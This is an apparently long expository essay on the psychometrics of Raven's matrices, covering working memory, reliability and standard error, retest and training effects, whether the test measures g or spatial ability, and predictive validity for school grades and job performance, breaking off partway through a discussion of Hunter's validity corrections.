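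Goal management depends on working memory, and some psychologists have concluded that matrices largely measure working memory. The most striking early evidence comes from the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks, the largest at the bottom. The player has to rebuild the stack on another peg, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Before moving the bottom disk, the player has to move all the disks above it, which first requires moving all but the largest of those, and so on. The player therefore has to remember a chain of unfinished goals.

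Carpenter and colleagues taught this method to 45 students, so that they had little left to discover. The students' errors on the puzzle then correlated .77 with their errors on the APM, which is nearly as high as the correlation between two sittings of Raven's test. But the correlation fell to .57 when the researchers left out the nine lowest scorers. They also acknowledged that the puzzle itself takes some abstraction, because the player has to recognise the same smaller stack in many positions.

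Other studies have found anything from weak to very strong correlations between working memory and matrix scores. Some of this range comes from how researchers measure working memory. Von Gugelberg used a single task, in which people repeated a sequence of squares that lit up on a screen, and found a correlation of .41 with matrix scores. Schmiedek and colleagues used several tasks and corrected for measurement error, and the correlations they found before practice were at least twice as high. The correction alone cannot account for the gap, because if both of von Gugelberg's measures had a reliability of .80, correcting for error would raise .41 only to about .51. Several tasks also cover more of working memory than one task does.

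If working memory limits performance because people have to keep track of several rules, it should matter most on items with the most rules. Preuß and Preckel report in their review that newer studies have not consistently found this. People with good working memory often have as much of an advantage on simple items as on complex ones, which is hard to explain if the advantage comes from keeping track of several rules.

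Some researchers therefore suggest that working memory helps people find or learn new rules, for example by helping them ignore irrelevant figures. If so, teaching people the rules before the test should weaken the link between working memory and matrix scores, but it tends to strengthen it. One interpretation is that teaching reduces differences in rule finding, so working memory accounts for more of the remaining differences in scores. Tests of rule finding should then predict matrix scores when nobody has been taught the rules. In one of the few studies to check, they did not predict scores, whether or not people had been taught.

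Working memory might also matter because it allows people to use constructive matching, which requires them to hold a partly built answer in mind. Of four studies that von Gugelberg cites, two found that strategy accounted for at least part of the link between working memory and matrix scores. A third found that the strength of the link depended on strategy, and the fourth found neither.

The evidence supports a link between working memory and matrix reasoning, often a substantial one, but it does not show that matrix reasoning is mostly working memory. Storage may matter less than the theory of goal management suggests. *A Log File Analysis on the Validity of Partial Solutions* (Weber, Krieger and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research in which splitting the problem into separate rules was crucial, and remembering the solutions to rules already solved mattered less. The paper's own data,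 apparently from the same 198 people as the later study of the test without options, fit this. People who solved more rules tended to finish one before starting the next, while those who solved fewer jumped back and forth. The symbols a person had already chosen stayed on the screen, which reduced the need to remember them, but the weaker solvers still had trouble keeping the rules apart.

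## How reliable are matrix scores?

Someone who solves 42 matrices today might solve 39 or 45 next week even if their reasoning ability hasn't changed. Psychologists estimate this random error mainly by checking how strongly the items in one sitting correlate with each other (internal consistency) or by testing the same people twice and correlating their scores (retest stability). The two methods measure different sources of error, so they can give different figures for the same test.

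### One sitting or two

The usual measure of internal consistency is Cronbach's alpha. If all the items vary about equally, it depends only on the number of items, k, and the average correlation between two items, r:

alpha = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

*Psychometric properties of the Raven's Standard Progressive Matrices in a Portuguese sample* (Queiroz-Garcia, Espirito-Santo and Pires, 2021) reports an alpha of .94 among 522 people aged 12 to 95 who took the Standard form (SPM) without a time limit. With 60 items, an alpha this high requires an average correlation between items of only about .21. A single matrix is a poor measure of ability, but the errors largely cancel over 60 of them. The test's manual reports that most earlier studies found values above .90, with .91 the most common.

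Alpha does not detect errors that affect a whole sitting. Someone who slept badly may do worse on every item, so the items still correlate, and alpha includes the effect of the bad night as part of the person's ability. A strict time limit can also raise alpha, because slow workers miss all the last items.

Retest stability counts the effect of a bad night's sleep as error, but it also counts real change as error. It misses any change that is the same for everyone, so if every test-taker gains three points, the correlation between the two sittings is still 1. Remembering earlier answers can also make scores look more stable than they are.

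The manual gives retest correlations of .83 to .93 for the SPM. Queiroz-Garcia and colleagues found .82 after almost five months, but they retested only 12 people, so the true figure could be anywhere from about .47 to .95.

Over longer periods, matrix scores are less stable than those of many other tests. In *The Stability of Cognitive Abilities*, Breit, Scherrer and colleagues (2024) combined 205 longitudinal samples with more than 87,000 people. For 20-year-olds retested after five years, they estimated a correlation of .80 for general intelligence. Among measures of fluid ability, the estimates were .63 for Raven's matrices, .72 for culture-fair tests like Cattell's and .79 for a mix of tests. The mix may be more stable partly because it depends less on skill at any one kind of puzzle. The samples also differed in other ways, so the gap may not be entirely due to the tests.

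### How far off one score can be

The standard error of measurement converts reliability into points on a scale:

standard error = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

On the usual IQ scale, a reliability of .90 gives a standard error of measurement of 15 × √.10, or 4.7 points. If the errors follow the normal curve, about 95 percent of a person's scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of their true score, the average they would get over many sittings if they learned nothing from the earlier ones.

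| Reliability | Standard error (IQ points) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| .94 | 3.7 | 7 either way |
| .90 | 4.7 | 9 either way |
| .70 | 8.2 | 16 either way |
| .66 | 8.7 | 17 either way |

If a test has a reliability of .66, a score of 115 is compatible with a true score from 98 to 132. High scores also tend to be too high, because people whose luck raised their scores are more common at the top. If someone gets 130 on such a test, the best estimate of their true score is 100 + .66 × 30, or about 120.

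The .70 in the table is Pearson's figure for its 15-item adaptive test, from a computer simulation of 2,000 test forms. This is close to the highest reliability that 15 items can give under the Rasch model. An item gives at most .25 units of information, so 15 perfectly chosen items give 3.75. The error variance is then 1 ÷ 3.75, or about .27, on a scale where people's scores have a variance of about 1, so the reliability is about .73.

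Pearson suggests that employers who let applicants take the test at home could retest them under supervision and look for suspicious drops. But each score has a standard error of 8.2 IQ points, so the standard error of the difference between them is 8.2 × √2, or 11.6 points. An honest applicant's two scores will differ by more than 23 points about one time in twenty.

### Why students and short tests give lower figures

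Reliability depends on who takes the test. In the Portuguese sample, raw scores had a standard deviation of 12.03 and therefore a variance of 144.7. If 6 percent of that was error, the error variance was 8.7. The 107 people with higher education had a standard deviation of only 8.07, or a variance of 65.1. If their scores contained the same amount of error, the reliability among them was

1 − 8.7 ÷ 65.1 = .87

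Graduates differ less from one another, so the same error makes up a larger share of the differences between their scores, even though the test is no less accurate for them. Psychologists call this range restriction, and it affects the many studies that test only university students.

Age differences helped to raise alpha in the Portuguese sample, because older people scored much lower than younger ones. IQs compare people of the same age, so these differences shouldn't count toward their reliability. Among people in their twenties, the standard deviation was 7.84, and the same calculation gives a reliability of .86. The standard error of an IQ is then 5.6 points instead of 3.7.

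Shortening a test also lowers its reliability, because fewer errors cancel. If a new form is m times as long as the old one and its items are equally good,

new reliability = m × old reliability ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × old reliability)

Based on the reliability of .87 for graduates, a form with 36 items (m = .6) would have a reliability of .80, and one with 18 items (m = .3) would have .67. The main part of the Advanced form (APM) has 36 items, and some researchers give students a half-length version with 18. These estimates are probably somewhat low for the APM, since Raven chose its items for able people, who find many SPM items too easy to be informative.

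Some published reliability figures for short forms are too high. In *Searching for G*, Garcia-Garzon, Abad and Garrido (2019) report an alpha of .92 for just 12 SPM items. They analysed tetrachoric correlations, which estimate how strongly two items would correlate if performance on each were measured on a continuous scale instead of as right or wrong. These are usually higher than ordinary correlations, so if the alpha was calculated from them, as seems likely, it overstates the reliability of the number of correct answers.

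### Correcting correlations for error

Random error weakens the correlation between two tests. To estimate what the correlation would be without error, psychologists use the correction for attenuation:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Suppose a short matrix test with an estimated reliability of .66 correlates .50 with an analogies test with a reliability of .90. The correlation corrected for unreliability is .50 ÷ √(.66 × .90), or .65. If the true reliability of the matrix test is .80, the corrected correlation should be .59. Underestimating reliability makes abilities look more closely related than they are, and can produce correlations above 1, like Spearman's.

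When people take the same test twice, the formula amounts to dividing the correlation between their scores by the test's reliability. Breit and colleagues did this for the studies that reported reliability, and the estimated stability of fluid ability rose from .71 to .82. So measurement error explains some of the changes in people's rank order. The rest could be real change in ability, or the effects of good and bad days, which alpha does not count as error.

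### Do the items measure one thing?

A high alpha does not show that all the items measure the same ability. A test with 30 vocabulary questions and 30 matrices could have a high alpha because it has many items and the two abilities correlate.

Garcia-Garzon and colleagues examined this question for the last 12 items of the SPM, which other researchers had proposed as a short test of general intelligence. Using existing answers from 499 undergraduates who had no time limit, they estimated the number of dimensions with parallel analysis and with a network method that groups items by their links. Most results pointed to two dimensions, and the network method separated the first six items from the last six.

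They then fitted bifactor models, with a second factor for the last six items. The general factor accounted for 74 to 80 percent of the variance the items shared and 75 to 80 percent of the variance in total scores. Both exceed the usual benchmarks (60 and 70 percent), so the researchers concluded that the test is "essentially unidimensional".

This is a reasonable conclusion for the total score, but the second factor is not negligible. The last item had a loading of .80 on it and only about .3 on the general factor. The researchers calculate that, in the worst case, the second factor alone could produce a correlation of .41 between the total score and another measure.

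It is unclear what this factor is, but it can't be speed, because there was no time limit. Between 76 and 91 percent of the students solved each of the first six items, while 32 to 39 percent solved each of the last three. Such differences in difficulty can create an apparent second factor by themselves, and so can guessing, which matters most on hard items. People may also learn during the test, but the hardest items come last, so learning can't be separated from difficulty in these data.

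### What happens on a second sitting

Most people do better the second time they take an ability test. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* (Sommer and Arendasy, 2025) reports average gains of 0.37 to 0.42 standard deviations (about 6 IQ points) when people repeat the same form, and 0.22 to 0.23 (about 3 points) when they take an alternate form. *Retest effects in cognitive ability tests* (Scharfen, Peters and Holling, 2018) combined 122 studies of many kinds of ability and found no further gains after the third sitting.

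Some studies find larger or longer-lasting gains. In *Investigating retest effects in cognitive ability tests*, Pallentin, Rummel and Danner (2026) tested 203 people three times on a broad battery, and scores rose by about 10 IQ points each time. In *The Impact of Situational Test Anxiety on Retest Effects*, people took a matrix test seven times, and their scores improved up to the fourth test.

*Mechanisms and Implications of Retest Effects in Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices* (Neaton, 2023) tested whether remembering answers could explain the larger gains on identical forms. The study had 555 American undergraduates in two online sessions about a week apart. One group had ten minutes for the same 18 APM items each time, another got a different 18 items the second time, and a third took the matrices only in the second session. If people remembered answers, the first group should have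 improved more than the second. These two groups both improved slightly, with no significant difference between them, and Neaton concluded that people had learned better strategies.

The experiment is stronger evidence against memory as the cause of the gains than it is for strategy. The average gain was about a tenth of a standard deviation, so the groups had little room to differ. The groups would also probably have gained equally if people had understood the task better or felt less nervous.

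But the meta-analyses fit the strategy explanation better than they first appear to. Sommer and Arendasy point out that when alternate items look different but follow the same rules as the originals, people often gain almost as much as they do on identical items. They argue that people refine their strategies on items they find fairly easy, because these leave them enough attention to notice what works. This would explain why able people tend to gain more, since they find more of the items easy. It would also explain why people gain less after a first sitting on an adaptive test, which gives everyone items they solve only about half the time.

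Nervousness probably affects scores too. In the study with seven sittings, the largest gain came at the second, when anxiety also began to interfere less with performance. A higher second score is the better measure of ability if the person improved by being calmer, but the first score is better if the gain came from learning tricks that work only on matrices.

Neaton found no sign that retaking the matrices made the scores less valid. Matrix scores from the first session correlated .47 with a combination of two other reasoning tests, and those from the second session correlated .56. The correlation may have risen because everyone took the other tests in the second session, so a good or bad day could affect both scores. For the group that first took the matrices in the second session, the correlation was .50, which was not significantly different from either figure.

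### Can training raise fluid ability?

Matrix scores can rise after practice because fluid ability has increased or only because people have become better at matrices. Suppose a matrix test has a loading of .8 on fluid ability and .6 on a skill specific to matrices, and that people score 0.4 standard deviations higher after practice. Their fluid ability may have risen by 0.5 standard deviations (.8 × 0.5 = 0.4), or their skill at matrices by 0.67 (.6 × 0.67 = 0.4). To find out which, researchers need a different test, such as number series. If that test has a loading of .7 on fluid ability, scores on it should rise by 0.35 standard deviations in the first case and not at all in the second.

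Kyllonen and colleagues note that many training studies used a single test, such as Raven's, and recommend using several kinds of reasoning test. Sommer and Arendasy report that score gains from retesting and test preparation do not extend to broader abilities.

The best-known attempt to raise fluid ability trained people's working memory instead of having them practise matrices. If working memory limits reasoning, improving it should improve reasoning. In 2008, Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues had people practise the dual n-back task for 8 to 19 days, about 25 minutes a day. People doing this task watch a series of positions on a screen while hearing a series of letters, and signal whenever a position or letter matches the one a set number of steps back. The number of steps rises as they improve. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* (2023) reports that the trained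 groups did better than untrained groups on a matrix test afterwards, with training explaining 7 percent of the variance in scores.

The untrained groups did nothing between the two tests. People who have trained every day for weeks may expect to improve and so try harder. An active control group, which spends the same time practising something else, makes the comparison fairer.

Later studies with such groups found no benefit for fluid ability. In *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* (2013), young adults did 20 sessions of either dual n-back or a task tracking moving objects. Both groups got much better at their own task and were still better six months later, but neither improved more than an untrained group on any other test. In *Working memory training in healthy young adults*, Clark, Lawlor-Savage and Goghari (2017) randomly assigned people to six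 weeks of working-memory training, speed training or no training. Their results also suggested that working-memory training had no effect on other abilities.

Kyllonen and colleagues cite several successful replications as well as failures, and some meta-analyses that found small gains in fluid ability. But the choice of control group seems to explain much of the disagreement. *Adaptive working memory training does not produce transfer effects* (2022) notes that meta-analyses that separate active from passive control groups typically find no benefit for abilities unlike the trained one. *Cognitive Training* (2022), a review of several meta-analyses, puts the effect close to zero when the control group is active.

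The training does not improve working memory much. *Can we enhance working memory?* (2024) combined 52 comparisons covering 3,737 people and found a gain of only 0.18 standard deviations on working-memory tasks unlike the trained ones. On the generous assumption that each standard deviation of working memory adds half a standard deviation of fluid ability, that gain would raise fluid ability by 0.09 standard deviations, or about 1.4 IQ points. A study would need nearly 2,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting such a small difference in scores after training. The failed replications therefore can't rule out a tiny benefit, but they make it unlikely that the gains reported in 2008 were mostly gains in fluid ability.

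## Do the matrices measure general intelligence, fluid reasoning or something narrower?

People can get better at matrices without getting better at other kinds of reasoning, so matrix scores must reflect something besides reasoning. Psychologists disagree about how much. The American psychologist Arthur Jensen (1998), in *The g Factor*, thought it was very little. He wrote that when researchers factor the matrices with a variety of other tests, the matrices are usually among the two or three tests with the highest loadings on general ability (g), at around .80. He thought the test's most distinctive feature was probably "its very low loadings on any factor other than g". He had never seen an analysis of a diverse set of tests in which the matrices loaded most heavily on a factor other than g.

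For this reason, researchers often use the matrices as a marker for g. They add the matrices to a set of unfamiliar tests and, if the matrices load highly on the general factor, judge the other tests against them.

Other abilities could contribute more to matrices scores than these observations suggest. A test with a loading of .70 on g and .45 on a spatial factor would also have its largest loading on g, though spatial ability would account for 20 percent of its variance. The marker method can also mislead. Horn pointed out that a battery with many spatial puzzles produces a general factor weighted towards spatial ability. If the matrices also depend on spatial ability, they will load highly on that factor even though it is a poor estimate of g.

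Smirni notes that many people regard the matrices both as the test most specifically designed to measure g and as the purest measure of fluid ability (Gf). They cannot be a perfectly pure measure of both unless g and Gf are the same.

### Three conditions for a pure measure

Gignac (2015), in *Raven's is not a pure measure of general intelligence*, set out what the claim of purity implies:

1. The matrices have a remarkably high correlation with g.
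2. They share no variance with a group factor, such as the part of Gf that is unrelated to g.
3. They have almost no test specificity, which is reliable variance that a test shares with no other test in the battery.

He described the earlier factor analyses as very mixed and concluded that the test is not pure. On the third condition, *Seeing Reason* (Waschl, 2017) cites his estimate that up to 25 percent of the variance in matrix scores may be specific to the test.

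That figure is hard to reconcile with Jensen's. If 25 percent of the variance is specific to the matrices and 10 percent is random error, 65 percent is left for g and the group factors. A loading of .80 on g would account for 64 percent, leaving 1 percent for everything else the matrices share with other tests. A loading of .70 would account for 49 percent, leaving 16 percent for the group factors.

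Specificity also depends on which other tests are in the battery. If a battery has only one matrix test, skill at matrices counts as specific variance, but if researchers add a second, the two tests share that skill and it can show up as a group factor. Neither analysis would show what the skill consists of, which might be familiarity with the usual rules or a knack for separating overlapping figures.

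### Can people solve the items just by looking?

In 1974 the American psychologist Earl Hunt argued in "Quote the Raven? Nevermore!" that people can solve several of the items by perception, without the analytical reasoning that an intelligence test should require. If diagonal stripes run across a whole matrix, for example, a test-taker can imagine them continuing through the gap and pick the piece that fits, without working out any rule.

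Waschl explains that Hunt studied the 12 practice items of the Advanced form (APM) and designed a computational model that could use either a perceptual or an analytic strategy. If people also use different strategies, two people could get the same score with different abilities. But Carpenter and colleagues, whose programs solved most of the main APM items, argued that perceptual strategies like Hunt's do not work on those items. Hunt's objection therefore applies more to the easy items, including the early ones in the Standard form (SPM).

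In 1995 Richard DeShon and colleagues extended the objection to the harder items. They listed ten rules for solving the APM and classified six as visuospatial, such as laying one figure over another or rotating a figure. They had some people talk aloud while solving the items, because talking can interfere with visual thinking. These people did worse than a silent group on 57 percent of the visuospatial items but equally well on the analytic ones.

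This is reasonable evidence that some items involve visual thinking, but researchers disagree about which ones. DeShon and colleagues classified adding and subtracting figures as visuospatial. Others have called the same operation analytic, and researchers in a 1997 brain-imaging study classified progressions as visual instead. *Distinct neural substrates of visuospatial and verbal-analytic reasoning* also links visual and analytic items to different parts of the brain.

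If the items measured two abilities in different proportions, a factor analysis of the items should find two factors. Most analyses of the APM, including Waschl's own in three samples, find that one factor is enough. But one factor can reflect more than one ability. An exam of arithmetic problems written in French would test both French and arithmetic, and if every question required the two in about the same proportion, one factor could account for the scores. To find out whether the matrices also measure a mixture of abilities, researchers have to compare them with other tests.

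### Adding spatial tests to the prediction

Phillip Ackerman and colleagues argued in 2002 that the matrices have too large a spatial component to be the best marker of general intelligence. Waschl tested this idea by predicting matrix performance from reasoning tests without figures, then adding tests of visual processing (Gv), such as mental rotation and paper folding. If the matrices measure only reasoning, adding the spatial tests should not improve the prediction.

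One sample took verbal analogies as the reasoning test. The other two took a test in which one set of letters breaks a pattern that the others follow. The table shows how much of the variance in matrix performance the tests explained, with random error removed:

| Sample | Matrix test | Reasoning alone | Reasoning and visual processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 353 Australian students | APM, 15 items | 60% | 74% |
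| 236 Canadian students | APM, 12 items | 45% | 57% |
| 287 Australian men aged 37 to 83 | SPM | 60% | 74% |

Adding the spatial tests raised the explained variance by 12 to 14 percentage points, which is 22 to 35 percent of the variance that reasoning did not explain. Waschl gives higher figures, from 34 to 56 percent, but these seem to include variance that visual processing shares with reasoning.

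Among the older men, the most useful single spatial test was finding a simple figure hidden in a complex one. This fits the earlier finding that overlapping figures make matrices especially hard.

Some of the extra variance may reflect reasoning rather than spatial ability. Each sample took only one reasoning test, and the spatial tests may themselves require reasoning. In the first sample, the rotation test showed how one object had turned and asked people to turn another the same way. This is a kind of analogy, so the test may have captured reasoning that the verbal analogies missed.

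An earlier study by Karl Schweizer and colleagues (2007) came to the opposite conclusion. Three spatial tests did not help predict APM performance once they had accounted for a reasoning test made of numbers and letters. Waschl suspected that grouping items before the analysis had hidden the effect, but her own results hardly changed when she grouped her items in the same way. The two studies also used different tests, and Schweizer and colleagues gave all 36 main APM items while Waschl used short forms. It is unclear which of these differences matters.

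### Sex differences as a clue to content

Comparing men's and women's scores can help show whether the matrices involve spatial ability. In two meta-analyses that Waschl cites, men outperformed women on mental rotation, a spatial skill, by an average of .56 and .73 standard deviations. Studies that estimate fluid ability from several tests tend to find little or no difference between the sexes. If men do better on the matrices, spatial ability is one possible reason.

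In 2002 Roberto Colom and Oscar García-López gave three reasoning tests to the same group of Spanish high school graduates:

- On the APM, men scored .28 standard deviations higher.
- On Cattell's Culture Fair test, men scored .10 higher, which was not statistically significant.
- On a letter series test, women scored .19 higher.

If the sexes differed only in fluid ability, the same sex would score higher on all three tests. Two years later, Colom and others found that men's advantage on the APM was no longer significant once they controlled for mental rotation. Waschl found a similar result among 353 Australian students.

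She also reviewed 94 studies of reasoning tests and estimated that men score .10 to .26 standard deviations higher on Raven's matrices. A small spatial component could produce a gap of this size. If men and women did not differ in reasoning, but men were .6 standard deviations higher in the relevant spatial ability, a test with a loading of .3 on that ability would show a difference of .3 × .6, or .18 standard deviations. If the two abilities are uncorrelated, the spatial ability would account for only 9 percent of the test's variance.

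Other findings fit this explanation less well. In Waschl's review, men had a larger advantage, about .31, on a figure series test whose designers had made the drawings large and easy to tell apart. Among her Australian students, men also did better on verbal analogies, by .32 standard deviations, compared with .27 on the matrices. Spatial content can't explain the verbal advantage, but the men who chose to study psychology may have been a more select group than the women. Controlling for mental rotation also removes some of the variance in reasoning, because the two correlate.

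Sex differences are therefore weak evidence about what the matrices measure, but better evidence against drawing broad conclusions from one test. Richard Lynn and Paul Irwing interpreted men's higher matrix scores as a difference in general intelligence, but the sex difference among the Spanish graduates reversed when the reasoning test used letters instead of figures.

### Jensen's concession to Cattell

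Cattell also objected to relying on the matrices. He argued in 1980 that his Culture Fair test has several kinds of item, which allows the parts of the score specific to each kind to cancel out. *Quote the Raven?* (Román, Escorial and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jensen, in a reply, accepted that this made Cattell's test the better measure of fluid ability. That is consistent with what Jensen wrote in 1998, because the matrices could be one of the best tests with a single kind of item and still be worse than a test that mixes several.

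Cattell's argument works for matrix skill but not for spatial content. Suppose that each of his four subtests has a loading of .70 on Gf and .30 on Gv, that these two factors are uncorrelated, and that the subtests share nothing else. The table compares one subtest with two ways of combining four:

| Score | Correlation with Gf | Correlation with Gv |
|---|---|---|
| One subtest with figures | .70 | .30 |
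| Total of four subtests with figures | .85 | .36 |
| Total of two with figures and two without | .88 | .19 |

The total of four figural subtests measures reasoning much better than one subtest does, but it also measures spatial ability (Gv) slightly more, because all four share a spatial component that accumulates along with reasoning. Replacing two of them with letter or word problems that have no loading on Gv cuts the total's correlation with Gv roughly in half. However, word problems also draw on vocabulary and other crystallized ability.

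In *Cross-cultural differences in visuo-spatial processing*, Gonthier (2022) classifies both Raven's and Cattell's tests as visuo-spatial and doubts that such tests are fair across cultures.

### A defence based on brain scans

Román and colleagues answered Hunt's title with "Quote the Raven? Always!" They scanned the brains of 104 Spanish students who had taken nine tests, three each for fluid, crystallized and spatial ability. They used the nine scores to calculate each student's standing on the three broad abilities and on g. They then looked for places in the brain where students with higher scores tended to have more grey matter, a thicker cortex or a larger cortical surface. They reasoned that if the matrices are the best single measure of g, the places linked to matrix scores should overlap with those linked to fluid ability and g more than the places linked to any other test do.

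They found such an overlap for grey matter volume in a small region of the right frontal lobe and for surface area in another region of the same lobe, but not for thickness. None of the other eight tests overlapped with both Gf and g in this way. Because earlier research had linked these regions to working memory and reasoning, Román and colleagues also took the result as evidence that the matrices are not mainly a perceptual test.

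This evidence is weak because Román and colleagues accepted results at p < .001 for volume and p < .005 for surface area without correcting for the number of places they had examined. Their surface maps had about 82,000 points, so about 410 would be expected to pass the .005 threshold even if surface area had no relation to test scores. Neighbouring points resemble each other, so these false results would tend to form patches that look like real findings. The key regions survived a correction, but that correction covered only a small part of the brain. The researchers describe the uncorrected results as exploratory.

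Overlap is also a crude measure. With 104 people, a correlation between test scores and grey matter had to reach about .3 to pass the stricter threshold. A test that correlated .32 with volume in the key region would count as overlapping and one that correlated .28 would not, although the difference could easily be chance. The scores for Gf and g also included the matrix scores, so some overlap was likely from the start.

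### What the test scores show

The correlations among the nine tests are more direct evidence, and the matrices do not stand out. They correlated .60 with g, the fourth-highest correlation. The highest was .73, for an abstract reasoning test in which people continue a series of figures. Román and colleagues acknowledge that the matrices did not rank highest.

One reason is that they used a short form of the APM, with a reliability of only .66. Correcting for the unreliability of each test narrows the gap:

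| Test | Reliability | Correlation with g | Corrected | Correlation with the other eight tests | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract reasoning | .88 | .73 | .78 | .57 | .61 |
| Advanced Matrices | .66 | .60 | .73 | .43 | .53 |
| Rotation of solid figures | .74 | .61 | .70 | .44 | .51 |
| Numerical reasoning | .82 | .62 | .68 | .45 | .50 |

All the correlations with g are somewhat inflated, because every test helped to define g. Even nine uncorrelated tests would each correlate .33 with their total, since each contributes a ninth of the total's variance. The correction inflates the correlations further, because it assumes that errors in the two measures are unrelated, but a lucky guess on the matrices raises both the matrix score and the estimate of g.

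The last two columns avoid this problem by comparing each test with the total of the other eight, calculated from the published correlations. The abstract reasoning test is still ahead. After correction the matrices come second of the nine, but a sample of 104 is too small to establish a difference between .61 and .53. The data are therefore compatible with Jensen's claim that the matrices are usually among the two or three tests closest to g, but they do not show that the matrices are the closest. The corrected figures also assume perfectly reliable tests, whereas scores on this short form of the matrices have a reliability of .66.

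The correlations give Román and colleagues some support on spatial content. The matrices correlated .18 on average with the three spatial tests and .21 with the three crystallized ones, whereas a mainly spatial test would be expected to correlate more strongly with the spatial tests. The abstract reasoning test had a higher correlation with the spatial tests, at .30.

### When one matrix test is enough

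The evidence best supports the view that the matrices mainly measure fluid reasoning with figures, which is closely related to g. Some of the remaining variance in scores reflects skill at this kind of puzzle and probably visual processing. Whether that matters depends on how the scores are used.

With Jensen's own figure of .80 for the g loading, estimating g from one matrix score leaves a standard error of 15 × √(1 − .64), or 9 points on the usual IQ scale. The 95 percent range is then about 18 points either way, even for a test that meets his description. Five different tests, each with a loading of .80 on g and nothing else in common, would together correlate .95 with g, and the range would shrink to about 9 points either way. Jensen himself recommended combining several tests with high g loadings, because even these contain other factors, whose influence a weighted average greatly reduces.

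One full-length matrix test is enough when a study needs only a rough measure of reasoning, for instance to check that two large groups of volunteers are similar. It is also a sensible choice when the test-takers have no common language. In these cases the skill specific to matrix problems mostly adds noise to the scores.

Studies of sex differences or training require several tests, because skill specific to matrix problems could produce the result by itself. Important decisions about one person also require several tests. To measure Gf, a researcher could add letter series and verbal analogies to the matrices. Estimating g requires a wider range, including tests of vocabulary, memory and other broad abilities.

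Shortening the matrices or adding a time limit can also change what they measure. *Speeding RAPM* (Branwen, 2022) quotes a meta-analysis by Tatel and colleagues, which concluded that the speed and length of the test affect its construct validity. Evidence from the untimed 36-item test may therefore not apply to an 18-item version with a ten-minute limit.

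## What do matrix scores predict outside the test?

Schools and employers use matrix tests mainly to predict outcomes such as exam results or job performance. A test's predictive validity is the strength of the correlation between its scores and a later outcome. Many studies measure the outcome at about the same time as the test, which is quicker but gives weaker evidence about prediction.

Researchers also have to judge the outcome independently of the test. *Intelligence Process vs. Content and Academic Performance* (Ackerman, 2022) describes how Lewis Terman, who created the Stanford-Binet, treated IQ as the standard for judging school results. If a child's marks didn't match their IQ, Terman attributed the mismatch to poor grading or to influences such as the child's interests and personality, so it could never count as evidence against the test.

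### How to read a correlation of .3 or .5

If test scores and outcomes both follow the normal curve, the correlation between them gives the chance that someone with a particular score will do better than average:

| Correlation | IQ 85 | IQ 115 | IQ 130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| .2 | 42% | 58% | 66% |
| .3 | 38% | 62% | 74% |
| .5 | 28% | 72% | 88% |
| .8 | 9% | 91% | over 99% |

A test that correlates .3 with an outcome explains only 9 percent of the variance in that outcome. But 62 of every 100 people with an IQ of 115 will do better than average, compared with 38 of every 100 with an IQ of 85. That difference is useful to an employer with thousands of applicants, though a score predicts little about any one of them.

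### School achievement

The largest body of evidence on matrices comes from Peng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis on the Relation Between Fluid Intelligence and Reading/Mathematics*. They combined 680 studies with more than 370,000 people, and counted only nonverbal tests as measures of fluid ability. The raw correlations were:

| Test | Reading | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Matrices | .35 | .39 |
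| Series, analogies and other reasoning with figures | .35 | .43 |
| Spatial puzzles, such as copying a design with blocks | .33 | .38 |
| Combined score from several nonverbal tests | .45 | .45 |

If the matrix tests had a reliability of .85 and the school tests .90, correcting for measurement error would raise the matrix correlations to about .40 and .45. The combined scores probably predict better mainly because they contain more tests. For example, if three tests each correlate .35 with reading and .50 with one another, their total correlates .43 with reading.

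Fluid ability was also more closely related to harder schoolwork. It correlated .43 with solving word problems and .35 with calculation.

The main source on school grades is a meta-analysis of 240 samples by Roth and colleagues. *The Predictive Validity of Four Intelligence Tests for School Grades* gives its overall correlation between intelligence and grades as .44, or .54 after correction for measurement error and range restriction. *The Role of Strategic Emotional Intelligence in Predicting Adolescents’ Academic Achievement* (Jolić Marjanović, Altaras Dimitrijević and colleagues, 2021) gives the meta-analysis's corrected correlations by type of test as .44 for nonverbal tests, .53 for verbal tests and .60 for tests that mix the two. One of the samples, included in the example data of the statistics package psychmeta, consisted of 710 fifth-graders who took a German version of Cattell's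 Culture Fair test. Their scores correlated .33 with their grades before correction.

Marginal Revolution's *Intelligence predicts educational achievement pretty well* (2019) quotes a much higher correlation, .81, between general ability at age 11 and exam results at 16, from a study of more than 70,000 English children by Ian Deary and colleagues. But this is a correlation between two factors, which removes most measurement error, and the ability factor came from a battery that included verbal and numerical reasoning. General ability explained 59 percent of the variance in mathematics results but only 18 percent in art and design. Girls had no advantage in general ability, yet they did better than boys in every subject except physics, so something else must also affect results.

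Grades are harder to predict than standardized test scores, partly because a grade covers months of work and so also reflects self-control and motivation. *Does Students’ Level of Intelligence Moderate the Relationship Between Socio-Economic Status* reports correlations of .61 to .77 between general ability and standardized test scores.

The correlation with grades usually rises as children get older. In Roth and colleagues' corrected figures, it rises from .45 in elementary school to .58 in high school. But in Germany it tends to fall. *The Role of Need for Cognition and Its Interaction with Fluid Intelligence* explains that German schools sort most pupils into tracks by achievement after fourth grade, so pupils within each track differ less.

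### The old estimate for job performance

Most research on work uses general ability scores from mixed batteries, so it is only indirect evidence about matrices. Pearson argues for its adaptive matrix test by saying that the test is an excellent measure of g and that g is strongly associated with job performance. Even if both claims are true, the matrices should predict performance less well than a full battery. Suppose they correlate .70 with a battery's total score, which correlates .31 with job performance. If the matrices predict performance only through what they share with the total score, they correlate with performance at .70 × .31, or about .22.

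For decades the accepted correlation between general ability and job performance was .51. It came from John Hunter's 1983 analysis of an aptitude battery that the US Employment Service had tried out in hundreds of studies, and a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and Hunter made it famous. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, trace how Hunter arrived at it for jobs of medium complexity:

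1. The raw correlation between ability and supervisors' ratings was .28.
2. Supervisors often disagree about the same worker. Hunter assumed that their ratings had a reliability of .60, and .28 ÷ √.60 is .36.
3. Employees usually differ less in ability than applicants do, because employers have turned some applicants away. Hunter estimated that the standard deviation among applicants was 1.5 times as large, and corrected for this range restriction.

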